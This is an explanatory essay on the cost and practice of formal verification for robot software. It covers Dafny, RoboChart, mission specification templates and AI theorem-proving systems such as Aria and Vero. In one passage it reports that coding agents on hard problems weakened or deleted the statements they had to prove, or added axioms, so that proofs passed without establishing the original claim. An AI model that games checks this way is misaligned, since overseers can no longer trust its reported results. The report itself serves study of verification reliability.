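Some tools reduce the manual work by searching for most of the proof automatically. In the programming language Dafny, for example, the programmer writes the code, its specification and some hints, and a solver tries to complete the proof. But the solver's search depends on exactly how these are written, so renaming a variable or reordering two statements to be proved can make the solver fail or run out of time, even though the program behaves the same.

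Donaldson describes how this affected Amazon Web Services, which uses Dafny heavily. Its engineers reported that verified code stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits. The problem also affected their verified authorization engine, the software that decides who may do what. It grew worse as the program grew and eventually delayed new releases. These engineers knew how to use the tool, so more training would not have removed the problem.

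Donaldson had similar trouble with GPUVerify, a tool that checks graphics-chip programs for data races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. GPUVerify often worked without help, but when it could not find the conditions needed for a proof, it reported a possible fault that looked much like a real one. Switching to another solver could also change the running time greatly.

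Donaldson then turned to fuzzing, which tests software with many random inputs. An undergraduate in Donaldson's group built a fuzzer that found more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics chips, most of them in commercial products. Fuzzing cannot prove that no bugs remain, but it found faults that developers wanted to fix. Donaldson had the mathematical training for verification and still found testing more productive for large software.

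Another difficulty is that researchers often develop verification methods for simplified programming languages, while real programs also use macros, inline assembly code and third-party libraries. The makers of Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for faults in code, first had to make it read the many dialects of C that their customers used.

Street and colleagues explain that developers of robot software usually build components independently and connect them through a communication layer such as ROS, the Robot Operating System. Verifying one component doesn't show how it interacts with the others.

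### Weak demand from customers and regulators

Companies have less reason to overcome these difficulties if nobody asks them to. Only a minority of the people Davis interviewed raised this problem. They gave seven answers about decision makers seeing no advantage over testing, and four about formal methods earning no credit towards certification. Without that credit, a company pays for the proof and then for the same tests as before. Some interviewees also doubted whether a certificate based on formal analysis would stand up in court.

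Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents gave their own interest as the main reason to use formal methods, and regulators as only a minor one. Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that the relevant safety standards did not require formal methods even for the most critical systems. Azaiez and colleagues (2025) say that some standards can require formal methods, but also see a gap between what formal verification delivers and what regulators expect.

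Davis concludes that a decision by senior managers to use formal methods could overcome most of the barriers involving certification, cost and project organisation. That may be too optimistic about cost, since the decision itself doesn't reduce the work a proof requires. But it could provide money for training and better tools.

### When a proof pays for itself

According to Kleppmann, the expected cost of bugs in most systems is lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. A company that considers only its own money should verify a system if

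N × f × s × L > C + M

Here N is the number of systems the company sells, f is the expected number of failures per system, s is the share of failures that verification would prevent, and L is what each failure costs the company. C is the cost of the first proof, and M is the cost of keeping it up to date.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 delivery robots that last five years. Each robot has a serious accident about once in 50 years, so f is 0.1. An accident costs $20,000, and verification would prevent 60 per cent of accidents. The expected saving is

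1,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $1.2 million

If the proof takes four person-years at $200,000 each, it costs $800,000 and is worth doing. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse that conclusion.

| Situation | Saving for the company | Cost of verification | Worth it for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, no software updates | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| 500 robots, no updates | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | No |
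| 1,000 robots, 20 updates that each need two person-months of new proof | $1.2 million | $1.47 million | No |
| 1,000 robots, no updates, but others bear three quarters of the accident costs | $0.3 million | $0.8 million | No |
| 1,000 robots, no updates, but testing already prevents two thirds of the same accidents | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | No |
| 10,000 robots, 20 updates | $12 million | $1.47 million | Yes |

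When other people bear most of the cost of accidents, the proof would still save $1.2 million, but $900,000 of that would go to hospitals and injured people. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality because users bear costs that the developer does not. Verification would be worthwhile for the company again if it were liable for the whole loss. But if testing already prevents most of the same accidents, the proof costs more than it saves, even for society as a whole.

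The company would have to guess several of these numbers. A low failure rate takes many trials to measure, and the share of failures that a proof would prevent is even harder to know in advance. Several experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues said that most savings appear only later, for example through cheaper maintenance. A manager with a fixed development budget may therefore reject a proof that would eventually pay for itself.

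A company can also write a formal specification without proving that the code meets it. Hall argues that writing the specification reduces development costs because engineers find mistakes before they write the code. However, Hall had no comparison of the same software developed with and without a formal specification. Hall also thought that proving every step of development was probably too expensive for all but the most critical applications.

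### Where verification is routine

Several experts who commented in Garavel and colleagues' survey said that chip designers have used formal methods extensively for years. Others named railways, avionics, and cloud computing companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Their comments do not show how much of their work engineers in these fields verify. These fields have advantages that most robotics companies lack.

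| Field | Typical thing to verify | What makes verification practical or worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Two descriptions of a circuit always give the same results | One description serves as the specification, and a fault in a finished chip is hard to repair |
| Railway signalling | Two trains never get permission to use conflicting routes | Signals and points have few positions, and trains stay on the tracks |
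| Parts of avionics | Critical flight software meets its requirements | Failure can kill many people, and strict certification is expensive anyway |
| Parts of cloud computing | Only authorised users can gain access | One program serves a great many customers, and the company can employ specialists |

Chip design shows how tools can spare designers most of the mathematics. Engineers may first write a program that describes what a chip should do, then produce a detailed circuit design. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the program and the circuit always agree, so nobody has to write a separate specification in temporal logic. Donaldson reports that companies trust these tools enough to use them when approving designs, although Donaldson's group found bugs in several major ones by fuzzing.

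A robot designer seldom has an exact description of correct behaviour to compare with the program. The people around a robot, such as hospital visitors, do not follow fixed paths, and most robots depend on sensors whose errors are hard to describe. A small manufacturer also has fewer sales than a large one over which to spread the cost of verification, and may be unable to employ a specialist.

Frequent changes don't always rule out verification. Amazon continued to develop its cloud authorization engine despite trouble with Dafny, the language it used to verify the code. But the engine makes a narrow kind of decision that engineers can specify, and a mistake could give strangers access to many customers' data. A robot manufacturer might similarly verify only a simple fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and test the rest.

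### Mathematics as one part of the cost

The evidence suggests that companies rarely prove large programs correct mainly because of the cost, rather than a lack of mathematical training. Even people with the right training found such proofs slow to write and expensive to maintain, and Donaldson chose another method for large software. The shortage of trained people still adds to the cost. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4, so a company that wants such a proof has to find one of them or train someone.

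Effort is a weaker explanation for why designers rarely run small checks. A developer who already uses finite-state machines could check a model like the five-state corridor in an afternoon, without advanced mathematics. More likely reasons are that designers are unfamiliar with verification, that the tools do not connect easily to robot software, and that designers doubt whether a simple model captures enough of the real robot's behavior.

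Nobody has tested these explanations by giving similar teams different amounts of training, money or help with proofs and comparing how much they verify. AI that writes proofs may provide part of that test by reducing the need for specialists.

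## Handing the mathematics to tools and to AI

Designers can leave much of the mathematics to software. Some tools let them work with drawings and ready-made requirements instead, and AI systems can now write many of the proofs.

### Drawings that become models

RoboChart is a notation for drawing a robot's control program as a state machine, with boxes for what the robot is doing and arrows for what makes it switch. Robot programmers often draw such diagrams, but usually without exact rules for what they mean, so a computer cannot verify them. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) cites this as one reason for creating RoboChart, which gives every drawing a precise mathematical meaning.

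Like MissionLab, RoboChart comes with software that translates the drawing. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes this software, RoboTool. The designer draws the control program and writes the requirements in controlled English, which allows only certain forms of sentence. RoboTool turns both into input for PRISM, which calculates probabilities, or for FDR, a model checker that gives yes-or-no answers. It then runs the model checker and produces a report.

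The designer doesn't have to write any logic, but still has to describe the robot's surroundings. A RoboChart drawing represents the physical robot as a list of variables, events and operations that the program can use, such as "obstacle detected" or "move forward". The list doesn't describe surroundings such as a wet floor or a visitor. *RoboCertProb* (2024) adds a way to fill in constants and functions that the drawing leaves open, but somebody has to know the right values.

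The robot may also not match the drawing. RoboTool can generate C++ code, but *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) notes that it could not yet install that code automatically in ROS. If a programmer makes a mistake while connecting the code to ROS by hand, the verification will not reveal it.

### Templates for robot missions

Writing requirements is easier if somebody has already worked out the formulas. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and found that the same problems recurred. They wrote a catalogue of 22 templates, each with a description, examples and a formula. With their tool, PsALM, a designer chooses templates, joins them with "and" or "or", and gets a temporal logic formula.

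One of their examples is a robot that must visit the kitchen and the office. The sentence doesn't specify an order. A designer who wants the kitchen first might write

◇(kitchen ∧ ◇office)

This requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some moment and in the office later. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies it. The "ordered visit" template adds the missing condition:

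◇(kitchen ∧ ◇office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

The new part keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. Another template, "strict ordered visit", also stops the robot from visiting the kitchen twice before it goes to the office.

Templates could prevent some of the mistakes people make when they write formulas themselves. The most common mistake in the Brown University tests was leaving out an "always". The "delayed reaction" template, □(p → ◇q), already includes one. If p means the battery is low and q means the robot is docked, this is the battery formula from earlier.

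Choosing the right template is hard, even for the people who know the catalogue best. Two of the researchers independently examined 436 requirements from existing robot projects and found that the templates could express 370 of them. At least one of the two considered 102 of these ambiguous. They chose the same templates for 112 of the remaining 268, so they agreed on fewer than a third of all the requirements the templates could express.

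Menghi and colleagues also specified five missions with Bosch and PAL Robotics, and real robots carried them out correctly. This shows that the formulas can control a robot, but the study did not test whether designers untrained in logic pick the right templates. CROME, a mission-design tool that other researchers present in *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023), supports all 22 templates in the catalogue.

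### How AI writes a proof

Templates produce requirements, not proofs. Until recently, a person had to write most difficult proofs in a proof assistant such as Coq or Lean, which checks each step. An AI system can now take that person's place in the following loop:

1. The AI receives a statement to prove, along with the definitions it depends on.
2. It writes a complete proof.
3. The proof assistant checks the proof. If every step is valid, the task is finished.
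4. Otherwise, the AI receives the line where the proof failed, the error message and the part still to be proved. It revises the proof and tries again.

Suppose the AI has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. It correctly splits the task into proving Q and proving P, but then offers the fact P as a proof of Q. The proof assistant reports that Q is still unproved at that line and that P does not match it. The AI can then use the fact Q instead.

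A sound checker rejects any wrong proof, however convincing it looks. The kernel, the core of a proof assistant, accepts only steps that follow fixed logical rules, whether a person or an AI wrote them. An AI that makes 20 bad attempts wastes time and money but does not make the final proof less reliable.

However, the AI may weaken or delete the statement it has to prove, or add an axiom, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. The kernel may then accept a proof that doesn't establish the original statement. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, often saw general coding agents make such changes on hard problems. A separate program therefore has to confirm that the AI proved the original statement and added no axioms.

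### Every lemma in the core of Iris

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Aria, which uses Claude Code, a general programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent chooses its own approach and may try up to thirty times, whereas earlier systems made the AI follow a fixed procedure, such as predicting one proof step at a time.

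Kan and colleagues tested Aria mainly on Iris, a Coq library for verifying programs whose threads share memory. Kouskoulas and colleagues found the surgical software fault in a program of this kind. Proving a single Iris lemma, a smaller theorem that helps to prove larger ones, can take an expert hours or days. Kan and colleagues deleted the published proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules and had Aria write new ones. They ran three further tests the same way.

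| Test | Lemmas proved | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79% |
| Safety of Rust's standard libraries | 217 of 217 | 73% |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 of 318 | 76% |
| Parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean | 72 of 72 | 90% |

The core of Iris took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours, and another needed 28 retries. Nobody helped with the proofs once the run started.

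Kan and colleagues list eight earlier systems, which proved about 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. Most of those theorems came from other collections, so the figures are not directly comparable with Aria's. Earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight of the theorems in reglang, where the comparison is fairer.

Kan and colleagues attribute Aria's success largely to the agent's freedom to choose its own strategy. But Aria also used a newer and stronger model than the earlier systems, and the model clearly matters. In the same set-up, the open-source model Kimi K2.6 also proved all of a set of 40 lemmas with short proofs, though it took about seven times as long. When a proof needed more than about fifty lines, it often failed even after 30 retries.

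### What Aria already had

Iris has been public for years, so its proofs may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and from the project's history, so it couldn't look the proofs up, but it could still reproduce any that the model had memorized. They also report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the published ones. This is evidence against copying, but a model could reuse the idea of a memorized proof and write it differently.

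The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence because no Lean proofs of them existed. The model's training data could still have included Coq proofs of the same mathematics, so memorization may have helped, though nobody has measured how much.

Aria also had help that a robot designer would not have. Experts had already written the definitions and the statements to be proved, and had broken the large theorems into manageable lemmas. The Lean test suggests that smaller lemmas help. The Lean version divides its material into 72 lemmas, and the Coq version into 49. Aria proved 90 per cent of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt and 76 per cent of the Coq ones, although the change of proof assistant may explain part of the difference.

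### From lemmas to whole programs

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents with less of this help. It used 43 programs in Lean, based on real software, with a total of 2,705 specifications. The agents had 90 minutes per program to write the code, prove that it met every specification, and work out any extra lemmas they needed.

The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 of the 43 programs. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. These models are no longer the strongest available, so AI can probably do better now.

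The best agent met 87 per cent of the individual specifications, and its failures were concentrated in certain programs. If they had been spread at random, hardly any program would have been complete, because the programs averaged 63 specifications each (0.87⁶³ is about 0.02 per cent). Nine of the 16 unfinished programs had more than ten unmet specifications each. Many of these depended on the same few facts about the program, which the agent had not discovered.

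Better organisation can help with this. Yao and colleagues' system, CoCo-Prover, tracks which lemmas depend on which and reuses a lemma wherever it helps. When given the Vero programs with only the proofs left to write, it finished up to 26 of the 43, while ordinary coding agents using the same models finished at most three. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a library of reusable lemmas that an AI built automatically. The AI first completed the proofs for 3,835 of 4,191 programming tasks, then extracted 3,239 theorems that could be useful elsewhere.

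In a few Vero programs, an agent replaced an algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The specifications allowed this because they did not limit the running time. In a robot, this could be dangerous, because a slower program might exceed the reaction time that the braking proof assumes, even if all its answers were correct.

### What the proofs cost

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem, and that a second cost an average of $68 per problem on university-level competition mathematics. The paper estimates that proving the seL4 kernel at the lower price would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. The lower estimate covers the roughly 70,000 separate goals in the kernel's proof, and the higher one includes goals that people later revised or replaced,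 for a total of about 140,000.

This estimate is already less than the $4 million in salaries that the original proof would cost, at 20 person-years and the $200,000 per person-year assumed earlier. But the estimate assumes that AI could prove every goal at the average price and that people had already stated the goals.

Prices have since fallen. Xu and colleagues' own agent solved every problem in a collection of competition mathematics problems for an average of 17 cents each. CoCo-Prover verified 161 small programs for about $100, or 62 cents each. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost about $43,000, though many goals in a kernel are harder to prove than these programs were to verify.

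Even if proofs were free, a company would still have to pay for the specification and the environment model. In the earlier example of a company with delivery robots, verification cost $800,000. If half of that pays for the proof, free proofs would cut the cost to $400,000. Verification would then be worthwhile for a company with 500 robots, which would save $600,000. It still wouldn't be worthwhile for a company with 1,000 robots if other people bore three quarters of the accident costs, because that company would save only $300,000.

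AI may also make proofs easier to maintain. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after a program changes. When a small edit breaks a proof, as happened with Amazon's Dafny programs, an AI agent could also adjust the solver's settings and hints.

### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He reasoned that AI would make proofs much cheaper, and that people would need them more as AI wrote more of their code.

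Most evidence of uptake since then comes from research. Donaldson left large-scale verification for fuzzing but has returned because of AI. With no previous experience of Lean, Donaldson used AI to complete a sizeable proof, and says researchers in the field now routinely formalise their results. Amazon has developed an AI agent for another proof assistant, Isabelle.

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification because a language model's calculation of the next word fragment is an exact mathematical function, whereas no comparable formula defines correct behaviour for a hospital robot.

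These examples show that researchers and funders are more interested in verification, but not that it has become normal practice in industry. None of them involves a robot manufacturer. A better test of the prediction would be to repeat the survey in which only 15 per cent of developers of autonomous systems used model checking.

### A change of plan at ARIA

Keystone's funding comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

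In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had reserved £18 million for fine-tuning (giving existing AI models extra training for a particular purpose), but moved the money to software tools because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA also stopped focusing on gatekeepers because it considered timely international agreement on them less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, for example by securing important software.

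The programme is paying for an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to build models and proofs together. The work includes research on how to model systems that combine software, physical movement and chance, and on how people can review what the agents produce. ARIA also funds work on whose views of acceptable risk a specification should reflect. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

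The move away from fine-tuning fits the results from Aria, whose general-purpose agent needed no special training in proofs. Giving up the focus on gatekeepers is a larger retreat, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed that powerful AI systems come with guarantees. ARIA's tools may make such guarantees easier to produce, but developers will be free to ignore them.

### Can AI write the specification?

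People wrote or approved the specifications for both Aria and Vero. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can write its own. The study used 500 real problem reports from Python software projects, such as a complaint that a chart cut off part of a histogram. Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair the software, and a repair counted as successful if it passed hidden tests.

| Help the AI received | Successful repairs |
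|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Instructions to write a formal specification and verify the repair against it, with a verifier | 84 to 86% |
| A list of the functions and files to change | 88% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94 to 96% |

A correct specification helped considerably, but asking the AI to write one made almost no difference. The hidden tests also missed many faults. When an AI auditor looked for inputs that made the unaided repairs behave wrongly, their success rate fell from 85 to 58 per cent.

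Ma and colleagues then tested specification writing separately. Only 56 per cent of the AI's specifications passed a review by three AI auditors. The most common fault, in about 42 per cent of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. A specification with this fault for the hospital's robot might correctly describe how it must drive but omit the drawer that hands over the medicine, so a robot that never opened the drawer would pass verification.

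The 56 per cent figure is uncertain because the auditors were also AI models, and newer models may do better. Experts had found errors in only 7 per cent of the AI-written specifications they reviewed for *AuXSpec*, but those described short programming exercises. The difference suggests that AI is much better at specifying small, clearly stated tasks than at finding everything that matters in a large system.

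Researchers are also developing AI that translates ordinary language into temporal logic for robots and other machines, as in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes an agent that translates requirements into signal temporal logic and asks the user to clarify them. Asking is sensible because the original sentence leaves out some of the necessary information. For example, an AI can't tell from "visit the kitchen and the office" which room the hospital wants the robot to visit first, however good it is at logic. But someone at the hospital has to know the answer, which may be difficult for questions such as how close the robot may drive to a patient.

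### Can AI build the environment model?

AI can write the code for a model quickly, but Donaldson doubts that it can overcome state-space explosion. A language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system. Searching the earlier model with two robots and five doors would still take about eight months, even if an AI wrote the model in a minute.

AI may be able to avoid the search by finding a proof. The braking proof, for example, covers infinitely many states with one invariant. Such an invariant can be hard to find but easy to check, which suits the loop of proposing and checking. Finding proofs is also extremely hard in general, but Donaldson thinks AI does well at it because writing a proof is more like programming than trying every possibility. ARIA wants its toolkit to support a related method, in which an AI learns a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system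 is safe or stable.

An AI could also suggest which states to merge, but the designer would still have to judge whether the smaller model leaves out something important.

There is much less evidence about AI building environment models for robots than about AI writing proofs. The closest comparison again comes from *SWE-PROOF*. To verify a repair, the AI had to state assumptions about the existing functions that the new code relied on, which are part of that code's environment. The assumptions were wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases, so the AI was much better at describing existing software than at deciding what the repaired software should do.

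Software is an unusually easy environment to study because a computer can quickly run a function thousands of times. When Ma and colleagues built their test set, they compared each verified repair with the real software on at least 100,000 inputs. A delivery robot would have to drive continuously for 69 days to cross the corridor 100,000 times, and the visitors might behave differently by the end.

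An AI that has only the robot's manual could not detect that a freshly polished floor had halved the braking force. Somebody would have to test the brakes on that floor.
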